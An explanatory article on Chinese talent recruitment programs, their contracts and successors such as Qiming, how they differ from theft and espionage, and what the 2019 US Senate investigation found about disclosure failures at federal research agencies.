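# Chinese talent recruitment programs, talent spotting and the risk in US–China scientific exchanges

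## What talent programs and talent spotting are

A talent program is a government scheme that offers pay, research money or honors to attract skilled people to work for a country's institutions, full-time or part-time. Many countries run them, but China runs an unusually large number. *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, counts 8 to 10 leading Chinese programs, and perhaps several hundred when provincial and city programs are included. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan. Like its predecessors, it was meant to reverse a brain drain, since many of the Chinese students who earned doctorates abroad had stayed there.

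Talent spotting means identifying, before any offer, people who have useful knowledge or access and might be open to an approach. Corporate headhunters, universities and intelligence services all do it. In 2007 China's education ministry drew up a plan under which education counselors in Chinese embassies and consulates would list the Chinese-born specialists living nearby and find out, as the National Academies describe it, who was "inclined to return." This is not espionage, but such a list would be as useful to an intelligence service as to a university, and that overlap lies behind much of the American worry. US officials have long warned that conferences, visits and joint projects let Chinese recruiters find and approach Americans, often without specifying which kind of recruiter they mean.

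China's government began paying scholars to come home in 1987. The Chinese Academy of Sciences followed with its Hundred Talents Plan in 1994, and the Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. The FBI circulated a note on the programs in 2015. In November 2018 the Justice Department opened the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage and related offenses linked to China, and in 2019 a Senate subcommittee published its investigation of the talent programs. The department closed the initiative in February 2022, and the record of its prosecutions is still disputed. That August, Congress enacted limits on foreign talent programs. By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were planning talks among specialists who test advanced AI models, and the old worry about scientific exchanges applied to these talks too.

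### Open hiring, hidden jobs, theft and espionage

"Recruitment" can refer to any of four activities, which differ in how the law treats them, whom they harm and what would count as proof. A hypothetical chemist at a university in Ohio can illustrate all four.

Suppose the chemist resigns, moves to Wuhan and takes a chair that her new university announces on its website. This is open hiring, or return migration if she grew up in China, and the announcement is enough to prove it. For most people such a move is lawful. Staff of federal research agencies are an exception while they hold their posts, because the U.S. Code directs those agencies to bar their own personnel from any foreign talent program. David Zweig, a scholar of Chinese return migration, told the South China Morning Post that there is nothing wrong with enticing talent to come back. Ohio still loses a chemist, and she will make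 any future inventions elsewhere. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US office that coordinates defenses against foreign spying, classes such moves as "talent poaching" and treats them as a threat to national security. That concern about competition can be reasonable even though nobody has broken a rule.

Suppose the chemist keeps her job in Ohio, spends her summers on a second salary in Wuhan, and leaves Wuhan off her federal grant application. The second job may be lawful, since association with a talent program "by itself is not illegal," according to the same bulletin. Concealing it can be a crime, either as a false statement to a federal agency or as taking a salary under false pretenses. Caltech tells its researchers that federal authorities have generally acted against scientists for allegedly failing to disclose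 their participation, or for hiding it, and not for mere involvement. Concealment harms the employer, which pays for time it does not get, and the funder, which may be paying for research that someone else has already bought. A prosecution for this kind of concealment, with no charge of stealing or passing secrets, is a disclosure case. The prosecutor would want the signed contract, the form that omits it, and evidence that the chemist knew she had to report it.

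James Patrick Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, signed a Thousand Talents contract in 2017, then asked the university to release him from teaching so that he could care for a newborn child. He spent nearly all of the fall 2018 semester in China on full West Virginia pay. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to federal program fraud involving $20,189. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes his case on a page where it also says that talent programs "reward individuals for stealing proprietary information." Some may, but Lewis's guilty plea to fraud is not evidence that they do.

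The National Academies observe that a scientist who returns to China for good carries knowledge out once, while one who moves back and forth can carry it out regularly and may set up a laboratory in China that mirrors the American one. This is why part-time appointments trouble officials more than permanent departures do. Depending on the case, the knowledge may be secret or already published.

A scientist can steal trade secrets without holding a foreign job. If the chemist copies a company's confidential coating formula and gives it to a laboratory in Wuhan, she has probably stolen a trade secret even if the laboratory never pays her. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) describes two federal offenses. For ordinary trade-secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, the thief must know that the theft will harm the secret's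 owner and benefit someone else. Economic espionage, the more serious charge, requires only an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. A 2013 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, raised its maximum fine for an individual from $500,000 to $5 million. For either offense, prosecutors must show that the information was secret. Most academic work doesn't qualify because it is published.

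Export-control offenses resemble theft, but they harm national security rather than the technology's owner. The law requires a license to send certain technologies or technical data to certain countries, so a company can break it by sending its own property without one. Proving the offense depends on whether the item was on the control list, whether the sender had a license, and what the sender knew or intended.

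Finally, the chemist might agree to tell a generous "consultant" which of her colleagues hold security clearances and which are short of money, knowing that the consultant is an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is intelligence recruitment, which means persuading a person to pass information secretly to a foreign intelligence service. She commits a crime by acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, even if each fact she passes is harmless on its own. If she passed classified material, the espionage statutes would apply too. She puts her colleagues at risk, along with the government that trusts them. Proving the crime requires evidence of a relationship, such as instructions, payments, covert messages, and knowledge of who was on the other end. In practice, this category overlaps with theft. The Congressional Research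 Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2012) notes that people under indictment for economic espionage often face a foreign-agent charge too.

The case of Ji Chaoqun is an example of talent spotting. The Ministry of State Security recruited Ji in China before he left to study in the United States, then had him collect information on American aerospace engineers it might also recruit. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists his case under espionage.

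One person can do several of these things, and a hidden job could help conceal theft, but each needs its own evidence. A false statement on a grant form does not show that the person who made it stole anything, and a job offer does not show that the employer is a front for spies.

### Why federal grants require disclosure

Most disclosure cases depend on paperwork that few people outside universities see. An American professor who wants to run a large project usually applies for funding from a federal agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, or the National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields. The professor writes a proposal, and other scientists review it. If the agency approves it, the agency pays the university, which spends the money on equipment, students and part of the professor's salary.

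A funding agency has practical reasons to ask who else is paying a professor. It does not want to pay for an experiment that another sponsor is already funding, and it needs to know whether the professor has enough time to do the work. Another sponsor may also have a claim on the results or a reason to want a particular outcome. These concerns apply to American and Chinese sponsors alike.

The U.S. Code requires the main research agencies to make each key researcher on an application disclose the amount, type and source of all current and pending research support, and certify that the list is complete. This support includes foreign and domestic funding, whether paid to the researcher directly or through the university, and help with no cash value, such as laboratory space or students who work for free. If a researcher knowingly omits something, the agency can reject the application, end the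 grant, cut the researcher off from future funding or refer the matter to law enforcement. NIH also asks whether a project has a "foreign component," meaning that a significant part of the work takes place abroad, according to William & Mary's *U.S. Federal Agency Specific Requirements*. Stony Brook University's *Federal Sponsor Disclosure Requirements* explains that the duty continues after the application, as most federal sponsors want reports throughout a project.

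Congress passed the general statute only in January 2021. Many of the best-known cases concern earlier conduct, when the duty rested on each agency's own rules and on older laws against fraud and false statements. How clear a scientist's obligation was in those cases depends on what the agency's form required in the year of the conduct.

Universities can also have to pay over undisclosed funding. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes one that paid $500,000 in July 2024 over a researcher who had undisclosed funding from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, while seeking a National Science Foundation grant. Two others paid more than $300,000 and more than $700,000 later that year over similar failures to disclose.

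### How an intelligence service recruits

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes the six-step method that American case officers learn. An officer spots people who could meet an intelligence need, then assesses whether they have the right access and what might motivate them. Next, the officer develops a relationship with the person and tests whether they will respond to small requests. The officer recruits the person only after that, by asking for secret cooperation. The officer then trains and handles the agent, with instructions and debriefings, and finally either passes the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact.

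Much of a case officer's work comes between spotting a target and recruiting them. Burkett advises officers to start by helping with a small need the target has revealed, such as a visa or information about academic openings, because a favor creates a sense of obligation and a reason to meet again. Flattery also helps, as does getting the target to share a first piece of nonpublic information, even an internal telephone directory. People like to act consistently, so the next request then seems less of a leap. According to Burkett, CIA training discourages blackmail because coerced agents are resentful and do as little as they can.

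A conference could serve several of these steps, but spotting is the easiest. The program shows who works on what, and a good question from the floor shows who understands it. For an official meeting, the delegation list identifies potential targets in advance. Assessment can begin over coffee, where a stranger may try elicitation, which is drawing specific information out of someone in what seems a casual chat. Motives take longer to learn. Burkett cites research on Americans caught spying in which 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s said they did it for money, and a person's debts are hard to see at a conference. Development needs repeated contact, so an annual series of meetings is more useful than a single one, and an invitation to give a paid lecture can maintain contact between meetings. The request to spy would more sensibly come later, in private. A recurring conference could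 also give someone who has already agreed an innocent reason to travel and meet a handler.

Telling development from ordinary diplomacy can be very hard. Burkett's example of a small early commitment is agreeing that "two countries often need informal channels to better understand each other." Plenty of honest scientists believe this, and it is a common reason for holding such meetings, so the remark is not evidence about the speaker's motives. Later behavior may be, especially a request to move the conversation somewhere private or to share something outside the agenda.

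Burkett describes American practice, which Chinese services might not follow. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*, a notice about foreign recruiters, "particularly those in China," lists very similar warning signs: heavy praise, offers presented as scarce and urgent, and requests for easy written reports followed by demands for sensitive ones.

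### What a meeting could add

The recruiters in that notice pose online as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks, so the people they approach need never have attended a conference. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China used the social network Bluesky to offer "career development" in Shenzhen to researchers whom NIH had dismissed. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts upwards of $300 an hour was a front for the Chinese military. The University of Portsmouth (2022) reported that fake profiles of the kind that foreign spies and other malicious actors use had reached more than 10,000 people in Britain in a year. That figure is not specific to China and counts approaches, most of which presumably failed, but it suggests that a first approach now takes little effort.

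A specialist with a public job title already runs some risk of recruitment at home, so the question is how much a meeting adds to that risk. For example, two AI evaluators, specialists who test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, might have the same employer, publications and online profile, but only one goes to a meeting with Chinese counterparts. The risk the meeting adds is the difference between their chances of becoming someone's agent. Espionage cases that began at a conference show that this difference can be more than zero, but estimating its size also requires some count of the people who attended similar events and were not recruited. The added risk may also vary with the type of recruitment, since a meeting could lead quite often to open job offers and hardly ever to espionage.

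## How the Thousand Talents Plan and its successors recruit

The Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 with a target of about 2,000 recruits in five to ten years. The Central Organization Department set that target in the program's founding rules, *海外高层次人才引进暂行办法* (Interim Measures for Bringing In High-Level Overseas Talent), which a Beijing university posted online in 2016. By 2017 the reported total was about 7,000, and the South China Morning Post's *China mutes volume on Thousand Talents Plan as US spy concerns rise* gave the same number in December 2018. Some of the recruits beyond the target came from branches that the Party added later. The youth branch alone chose at least 3,586 people, according to *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

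Under the founding rules, a recruit normally had to have a foreign doctorate and be no older than 55. The rules also called for a senior post, such as one equivalent to professor at a well-known foreign university or a high position in an international company. Entrepreneurs could qualify if they had experience starting a business abroad and either owned intellectual property or had command of a "core technology." The government promised recruits help with housing, taxes, visas, schools and a spouse's job. It also promised special terms for leading major research projects and for election to the national academies, which may have mattered more to ambitious scientists than help with housing.

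### The Party's role and the application

The Organization Department controls appointments to senior posts in the Party, the government, state companies and major universities. It housed the office that ran the program and led the program's working group. The rules list 18 bodies in the group, including the education, science and foreign ministries, the central bank, the police ministry and the United Front Work Department, which cultivates support for the Party among outsiders, including Chinese communities abroad. The Ministry of State Security is not listed, but it could still have been a member because the list ends with "and other units."

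Candidates came in through four channels, each for a different kind of employer. The science ministry ran the channel for major national research projects and, with the education ministry, the one for university disciplines and key laboratories. The central bank and the agency that supervises state-owned companies handled recruits for state banks and companies. People who wanted to start businesses in high-tech parks went through the science and human resources ministries.

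An application had three stages. First, the Chinese employer, a university or company, looked for a suitable person, got in touch and reached a preliminary understanding. It then applied to the agency in charge of its platform, which asked experts to review the candidate. Finally, the Organization Department's office consulted other ministries and sent the case to the working group for approval. Scientists could also nominate themselves directly to the office. The national call for applications, *2016年国家“千人计划”申报工作的通知* (2016), added a check by the employer's own academic committee and set a timetable from July to November.

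Ordinary Chinese universities did most of the talent spotting, and they gained staff and research money when a candidate succeeded. A chemist in Ohio, for example, would probably first hear of the program from a dean or professor in Wuhan, who might know her papers or have met her at a conference. A professor who asks her over dinner whether she has thought of moving is recruiting the way department heads do everywhere, but with unusual state backing.

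The Chinese state also kept records on high-level people overseas. The Central Organization Department planned a single database of them, with contributions from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. A separate "tracking plan" would keep the information current, partly through organized visits to China. The rules neither give intelligence officers access to this information nor bar them from it. Applicants supplied much of it themselves, and even those who were rejected would have given the state a useful account of their careers abroad. The 2016 call asked for a passport or identity card, proof of the applicant's overseas job, patents and publications, and evidence of the main projects the applicant had led or joined.

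### From returning to serving from abroad

China's early policy was to ask scientists to "return and serve" (*huiguo fuwu*). Officials later adopted a phrase that differs by one character, "serve the country" (*weiguo fuwu*), which scientists could do without moving home. The founding rules of the Thousand Talents Plan fell between the two, as they referred to return but required only six months a year in China.

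The Thousand Talents Plan's part-time track was for people who could not return to China full-time but would "serve the country" for short periods. Its rules, the Central Organization Department's *“千人计划”短期项目实施细则* (2016), required them to work in China for at least two months a year over three consecutive years. The central government paid each of them 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, and they could get the same sum again if they later moved for good. A full-time recruit who had not kept to the original agreement could, for special reasons, transfer to the part-time track. The department called this track a supplement and told employers to put full-time recruitment first.

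Other tracks required recruits to move to China. The Central Organization Department's *青年海外高层次人才引进工作细则* (2016) required recruited scientists aged 40 or under to return full-time. Foreigners with no Chinese ancestry had their own branch from 2011, which aimed to recruit 500 to 1,000 people in about ten years, according to CSET's translation, *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2020). The amounts below are the basic payments, which employers could supplement.

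| Track | Time in China | Payment and research money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, usually up to age 55 | Full-time for at least 3 years, by 2016 | About 1 million yuan, with a chance to apply for 3–5 million in research money | 2016 call; South China Morning Post |
| Part-time | At least 2 months a year for 3 years | 500,000 yuan | Central Organization Department |
| Youth, up to age 40 | Full-time for at least 3 years, by 2016 | 500,000 yuan, plus 1–3 million in research money | Central Organization Department; 2016 call |
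| Foreign experts without Chinese ancestry, up to age 65 | At least 9 months a year for 3 years | 1 million yuan, plus 3–5 million in research money | CSET |
| Top scientists, such as Nobel laureates, and their teams | Full-time for at least 5 years | Case by case | 2016 call |

Most of the trouble with American employers and funders comes from the part-time track, because its recruits usually keep their American jobs. The part-time rules also required a contract that settled who owned the results. Such a clause is sensible for a scientist with one employer, but it can create a conflict as soon as she signs if an American university already has a claim on her inventions.

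The 2016 call was more flexible still, encouraging employers to use talented people without insisting on owning them, on where they lived or on any fixed arrangement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Model Text of the Overseas Execution Agreement* (2022) is an optional template for fellows in another program who work from abroad. It was issued while China's borders were nearly closed, so it may reflect the pandemic as much as any recruitment strategy. Either way, a scientist can now work for a Chinese institution without creating a record of flights to China.

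### What the contracts require

In 2019, a Senate subcommittee investigating the talent programs described contracts with nondisclosure clauses, limits on quitting, and duties that could lead a scientist to set up a "shadow lab" in China duplicating their American research. Two US funding agencies have put contracts online with the names removed. NIH's *Appointment Agreement* covers a part-time professorship under a local version of the Thousand Talents Plan. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has published eight contracts, by the count in the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, as examples of malign foreign talent recruitment programs. Under US law, participants in such programs cannot receive federal research funding. NSF replaced the country's name with "CoC," for country of concern. The country in the examples discussed here is probably China, but the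 documents do not prove it.

Pay varies widely. The professor in the NIH agreement would get a bonus of 250,000 yuan (about $36,000) and up to 105,000 yuan (about $15,000) a year for living expenses, for one to three months' work a year. NSF's *Employment Contract* offers $50,000 a month and asks for up to nine months' work a year. American professors are commonly on nine-month contracts at home, so the two jobs could together require eighteen months of work a year. However, the work for the foreign university could include writing papers and grant applications from elsewhere, and the salary depended on time spent in the country, so the actual commitment could be much smaller.

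The same contract defines all "educational and academic achievements" that the scientist obtains in the position as an "assignment outcome," which seems to mean that the employer owns them. The clause does not cover everything the scientist does in the United States, but because the job includes work done abroad, it would often be hard to tell which job produced an idea. The scientist must also apply for three to five patents and publish 10 to 15 papers in three years, with the foreign university listed as the first institution on each. If an American grant paid for part of the research, this listing would credit the wrong institution.

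NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 6*, a renewal for a "strategic scientist," has a milder version. The foreign institution comes first only "as appropriate" for research done there. The scientist works up to two months a year, outside normal hours or as the home institution's policy allows, and the work must not conflict with research at home. An American research office would want to see these protections. NSF still includes the contract among its examples of malign programs, so careful terms alone do not make an arrangement acceptable to a US funder.

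Quitting is harder than in an ordinary consulting job. The scientist with the $50,000 salary must give 90 days' notice, and the employer must report the request to a national government department and get permission. Under the NIH agreement, the university must consent before the city's Party Organization Department reviews the resignation, and the professor may also be liable for breach of contract. NSF's milder example requires mutual consent. Apart from withholding money, it is unclear how a Chinese university would enforce these terms against someone living in the United States. A scientist who has hidden the job from an American employer is in a weaker position, because the Chinese side could reveal it.

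All three contracts require the scientist to bring in or train other people. The NIH agreement calls for guiding one or two postdoctoral researchers each year, and the professor in the NSF renewal must host young scholars in the American laboratory. The better-paid scientist must "introduce" high-level talent, invite two or three leading foreign scientists to work or lecture, and organize one or two international conferences in the foreign university's name, according to NSF. An American who accepts an invitation to one of those conferences may be helping a colleague meet a quota. The contract treats this as academic promotion and contains no request for secrets, but it gives the colleague a reason to learn who might be willing to move.

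The three contracts contain little direct evidence of overlap with recruits' research at home. The NIH agreement mentions cancer research with younger colleagues only "if time permits," and does not mention copying an American project. None of the three has a confidentiality clause, though the Senate subcommittee found such clauses elsewhere. The contracts show that some recruits accepted troubling terms, but not how many, because US agencies chose them as exhibits from a program with thousands of recruits, and no random sample appears to be public. The Strategist's *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists*, an Australian commentary generally wary of the programs, notes that many recruits sign, leave their old jobs and move to China without breaking any rules.

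Chinese officials knew that recruitment carried legal risks. The 2016 call told employers to assess legal and commercial risks before recruiting, and the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于做好2018年国家“QR计划”创新人才长期项目、青年项目申报工作的通知* (2018) told them to check an applicant's intellectual property, confidentiality agreements and noncompete obligations. These instructions are evidence against the claim that the program openly asked recruits to steal. They are weaker evidence about what happened in practice, because the program also rewarded people for bringing valuable technology and left the employers who wanted it to check whether recruits had a right to it. The US National Intelligence Council, quoted in the South China Morning Post, said the program facilitated the "legal and illicit" transfer of American technology.

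### The program goes out of sight

For its first decade, the program was a public honor. Reviewers for the youth branch published the names of proposed recruits so that others could object, and universities boasted of the people they had hired. On May 30, 2018, the Hunan Provincial Party Committee Organization Department was still using the program's full name when it circulated the new national call for applications (*转发《中共中央组织部办公厅关于开展2018年国家“千人计划”“万人计划”申报推荐工作的通知》的通知*, 2018). Two weeks later, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission cited the same call but wrote "QR plan," after the initials of *qianren*, "thousand people." Unless somebody edited the online copy afterward, officials had begun to avoid the name months before the China Initiative. The program was still easy to identify, because the Shanghai notice sent applicants to a website called 1000plan.org.

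The best-known instruction was a letter to employers about the safety of overseas candidates. The group reviewing youth applications sent it on September 29, 2018, and it appeared online on October 4, according to the website Nspirement. Employers were to arrange interviews by telephone or fax and avoid email. Social Science Space's *NSF Latest U.S. Agency to Scrutinize Foreign Role in Research*, quoting the journal *Nature*, attributes the instruction to the National Natural Science Foundation of China and adds that interviewers were not to mention the Thousand Talents Plan. The accounts are compatible because youth applications went to that foundation. The letter became notorious because employers were also to present the interview as an invitation to return to China for an academic conference or forum, a detail given in the Senate subcommittee's report.

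The candidates had already applied, so they knew why they were traveling. The false conference invitation would have misled other people, such as an American department head approving leave or an investigator reading the candidate's mail. This is good evidence that Chinese institutions used conferences as a cover story for job interviews, but not that they used real conferences to find people who had never applied. The evidence also does not involve intelligence recruitment.

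Chinese universities used real conferences to find recruits and stated this purpose in their invitations. In July 2018 Northwest University's *诚邀海内外优秀青年学者参加西北大学第三届丝绸之路青年学者论坛* (2018) invited scholars under 40 to a forum in Xi'an with both research talks and hiring talks. Fudan University (2018) advertised a larger forum in Shanghai for that December, with 21 specialist sessions on the first day and job discussions with departments on the second. It sought people who intended to apply through Fudan for the youth Thousand Talents branch or the university's own hiring program, and it offered food, lodging and a travel subsidy. The advertisement, which had a November deadline, suggests that the order to stop naming the program did not reach everyone or that some universities ignored it.

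By the end of 2018, silence about the program was fairly general. The South China Morning Post reported that the program had deleted recruits' names from its website to protect them, because many did not work in China full-time. A think-tank official in Beijing blamed the deletions on an American overreaction. Both explanations may be true, but the first is awkward for China's defenders, because the part-time recruits who most needed protection from an unfair investigation were also the most likely to have an American employer who should have known about the second job. *As China and US spar over tech, scientists would rather not talk*, by Huang and Lo, reported in January 2019 that researchers were reluctant to discuss their awards.

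Recruitment for the Thousand Talents Plan continued with another round of applications in December, BusinessDay reported, although civil servants and recruiters had orders not to use the program's name. According to CSET, China's science ministry absorbed and reorganized the program in 2019. *Information on “talent programs” that drew U.S. scrutiny has disappeared* (Normile, 2022) describes how the program slipped from public view.

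### Qiming and the other successors

The main replacement for the Thousand Talents Plan is Qiming, which revived the recruitment drive under a new name and format, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Japan Times (2023). Reuters spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter and reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023. Recruits could get help buying a home, and signing bonuses were usually 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). China's industry ministry oversees Qiming, according to the Inquirer's version of the story, *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs*. The change of ministry fits the program's greater emphasis on industrial technology such as semiconductors.

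The bonuses, which Reuters's sources put at 3 to 5 million yuan, are several times the 1 million yuan that the Thousand Talents Plan typically paid. The comparison is uncertain because the older plan also offered research money in the same 3 to 5 million range. The sources may have meant personal pay, or they may have included money that a recruit could spend only on research, which is a large difference for a chip engineer deciding whether to leave a job in California.

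Qiming does not appear on central government websites, and China does not publish the names of its awardees, according to Hi-Network's *China reportedly paying big bonuses for semiconductor expertise* (2023), which summarizes the Reuters findings. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*, citing the same investigation, adds that some recruits work in "sensitive" or classified fields. Yet recruiters have advertised the program openly on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency also lists an "Enlightenment Plan", almost certainly a translation of Qiming, beside the Thousand Talents Plan.

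Younger scientists have a more open route. In 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation of China began an overseas version of its fund for excellent young scientists, with public calls for applications. Its terms were close to those of the old youth branch. Applicants had to be about 40 or under, with several years of research abroad. Winners could receive 1 to 3 million yuan and had to take a full-time job in China. Because winners must give up their foreign posts, the fund should lead to fewer hidden second jobs than a part-time program.

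Cities and districts also advertise openly. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City offers up to 20M yuan in funding to cultivate tech talent* (2024) announced 10 to 20 million yuan for each of up to ten researchers every two years. The money is for developing outstanding scientists, not a signing bonus for foreigners. The Shanghai government's *Qingpu district launches six talent measures to power integrated industry development* (2026) announced more typical benefits in January 2026: subsidies of up to 1 million yuan, residency in Shanghai and help buying a home. Many such benefits are available to Chinese professionals who have never worked abroad.

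CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* lists 43 national programs and mentions more than 200 at lower levels. The count can mislead American readers because the programs have different audiences. CSET's *Mapping China's Sprawling Efforts to Recruit Scientists* explains that some are for Chinese citizens in China, some for the Chinese diaspora and some for foreigners, and that "overseas" talent in a Chinese document is not the same as "foreign" talent. For example, a Chinese citizen finishing a doctorate in Boston is overseas but not foreign. DTEX's *The Persistence of China's Talent System* finds that some local programs recruit researchers abroad under names missing from every Western screening list, and that some applications ask for intellectual property. DTEX sells services against insider threats, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its finding about names is plausible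 given the number of programs.

Since October 2025, China has also offered a K visa that lets young foreigners in science and technology come without joining a talent program or having an invitation from a Chinese employer. It includes no salary, research money or contract with a Chinese university. The visa belongs in the category of open hiring, along with the young scientists' fund and most city subsidies.

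As of 2026, an American scientist can read the terms of many Chinese offers online. The main exception is Qiming, the program that seems to pay best. It has no official website or public list of past recruits, so an honest candidate cannot easily check whether a person who claims to recruit for Qiming really does. An intelligence officer could make the same claim, and the large bonus and the request for discretion would seem normal.

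## The 2019 Senate investigation and the rules that followed

On November 18, 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a staff report on China's talent programs. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Tom Carper of Delaware was its senior Democrat. Over eight months, their staff examined seven agencies: the FBI, NSF, NIH, the Energy, State and Commerce departments, and the White House science office.

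Much of the evidence came from those agencies. The Energy Department supplied examples of laboratory employees recruited by talent programs, and the investigators obtained some recruits' contracts. Portman wanted more contracts than he got, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2021), the record of a hearing held the day after the report came out. He said he had not subpoenaed the rest because he had enough "to get a flavor for it," and suggested that the FBI had discouraged agencies from releasing them.

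The report's first major claim is that federal agencies responded slowly to the talent programs and coordinated badly, which the agencies mostly conceded. Its second is that American taxpayers had been "unwittingly funding" the rise of China's economy and military, in the words of the accompanying press release, *Carper, Portman Bipartisan Report Reveals Lack of Federal Response* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2019). The evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

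### What the investigators found at each agency

China announced the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. John Brown, then head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, told the senators that the threat had become clear in 2015. The FBI at first ran its response from its New Haven office, and headquarters took charge only in mid-2018. The FBI also took nearly two years to arrange to share the names of possible participants with the agencies that award research grants. In the meantime, an agency could have renewed a scientist's grant without knowing that the FBI had identified the scientist as a possible participant.

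NIH supports more than 300,000 researchers and staff, yet its grant compliance division made only 3 oversight visits in 2018, down from 28 in 2012. Michael Lauer, who oversaw NIH's outside grants, testified that offenders were a "small proportion" of scientists. Senator Josh Hawley asked how he could know that with so little oversight, and Lauer replied that NIH did not really know the extent of the problem. NIH was then looking into more than 140 scientists and had contacted more than 70 institutions. Hawley's question was fair, although more visits might not have helped much. An inspector checking grant records at an American university would probably not notice a professor's laboratory in China, and Lauer said that many universities learned of such laboratories only when the government asked about them.

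NSF had no employees dedicated to overseeing grants, according to Portman. In July 2019 it barred its own staff from talent programs, but the ban did not cover the more than 40,000 researchers it funded. Each agency also had its own forms for reporting outside support. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science, told the hearing that scientists often disclosed different things to different agencies. Common forms would make these discrepancies easier to spot.

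The report also criticized the State Department for refusing less than 5 percent of the visa applications it reviewed for possible technology theft. Edward Ramotowski, a State Department visa official, said the law allowed refusals on this ground only when an applicant's plans would violate export controls. He added that talent programs sometimes recruit people years after their visa interviews. Tougher interviews would not have stopped those recruits.

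The Commerce Department refused only 1.1 percent of applications for deemed export licenses. Under US law, giving a foreign citizen in the United States access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company in Ohio may therefore need a license before a Chinese engineer can work on a controlled chip design, even if the design never leaves the building. The low refusal rate could mean that reviewers were careless, or that companies mostly applied when they expected approval. It is a poor measure of theft, because engineers who plan to steal a design are unlikely to seek a license for it.

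### The case examples

The most alarming cases came from the Energy Department's national laboratories, where members of the Thousand Talents Plan had worked on sensitive research and held security clearances. Portman told the hearing that one member downloaded more than 30,000 files without authorization just before returning to China, which would have broken the laboratory's rules and perhaps the law. He did not say whether anyone in China received the files or whether the talent program had asked for them. He also did not say what the files contained, and they could have been a valuable archive of secret work or several years of one researcher's own data and drafts.

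Another member used intellectual property created at a national laboratory to apply for a US patent in the name of a Chinese company. Portman described this as "effectively stealing" government-funded research. The application would be good evidence of who claimed the invention, but proving theft would also require showing that the laboratory or the government owned it and that the scientist knew this. The main harm would be the loss of ownership, since a patent makes an invention public.

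The staff report also describes a professor who hosted visiting students from a Chinese laboratory with military links. This is a reasonable concern because students can learn techniques that no published paper explains well. But hosting them would normally have been legal if they had valid visas and the work was open research. The visits show that the students had access to an American laboratory, but a claim that they passed on anything restricted would need separate proof.

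NIH also found that some scientists who reviewed grant applications for the agency had shared them with others. This breaks NIH's confidentiality rules for reviewers, whether or not a talent program is involved. An application describes experiments that its author has not yet done, so a competitor who reads it can do them first.

The report withholds the names of program members. This protects people whom no court had convicted, but it also keeps outsiders from comparing the accounts with court records or asking the scientists for their side.

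### How common and how harmful

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the programs were not inherently unlawful, and Brown told the senators the same. Brown was concerned that they gave participants an incentive to take American research to China, which in some cases had led to grant fraud, trade-secret theft or economic espionage.

The hearing did not establish how often this happened. Portman asked whether people associated with Chinese talent programs made up a significant percentage of the FBI's economic espionage cases, and Brown said yes. Brown's answer was about the share of suspects who were in talent programs, but the risk depends on the share of program members who were spies or thieves. If the FBI had 40 espionage cases and 20 of them each involved one member of the Thousand Talents Plan, those 20 people would be about 0.3 percent of the plan's 7,000 recruits. Neither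 Brown nor the senators gave the true figures, which may be quite different.

Senator Mitt Romney suggested that thousands of people in the United States were intent on stealing technology. Brown answered that he had no exact number but that the FBI's caseload was significant. Romney then guessed that the number of people under prosecution was in single digits, and Brown agreed that it was not large. The small number of prosecutions could mean that the FBI was missing nearly all of the thousands Romney suspected, or that there were few crimes to prosecute.

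Agencies also tend to remember and report their worst cases. An agency would have little reason to open a file on a scientist who joined a program, told her university and did nothing wrong. The report's examples are therefore good evidence that serious misconduct occurred, but readers can learn little from them about the typical recruit.

Carper asked all five witnesses how much the United States had lost to China, or how to measure the loss. None gave a figure. Fall and Brown pointed to the growth in Chinese patents, though Fall acknowledged that only some of them drew on American research. Rebecca Keiser, who led NSF's international office, suggested counting Chinese papers that repeat work funded by US agencies. That would be a better measure, but scientists in different countries often pursue the same idea independently, so the count would still need evidence of who copied whom.

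Measuring the loss is especially hard for basic research, because NSF requires scientists to publish their results. Keiser worried about research reaching China before publication. Lauer said a "shadow lab" in China could learn of results early and avoid mistakes the scientist's American laboratory had already made. By this account, the United States often loses a head start of perhaps months or a few years, which may matter a great deal in a race for a patent but very little in other work. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, studied the problem for NSF and reported in December 2019 that its scale remained poorly defined.

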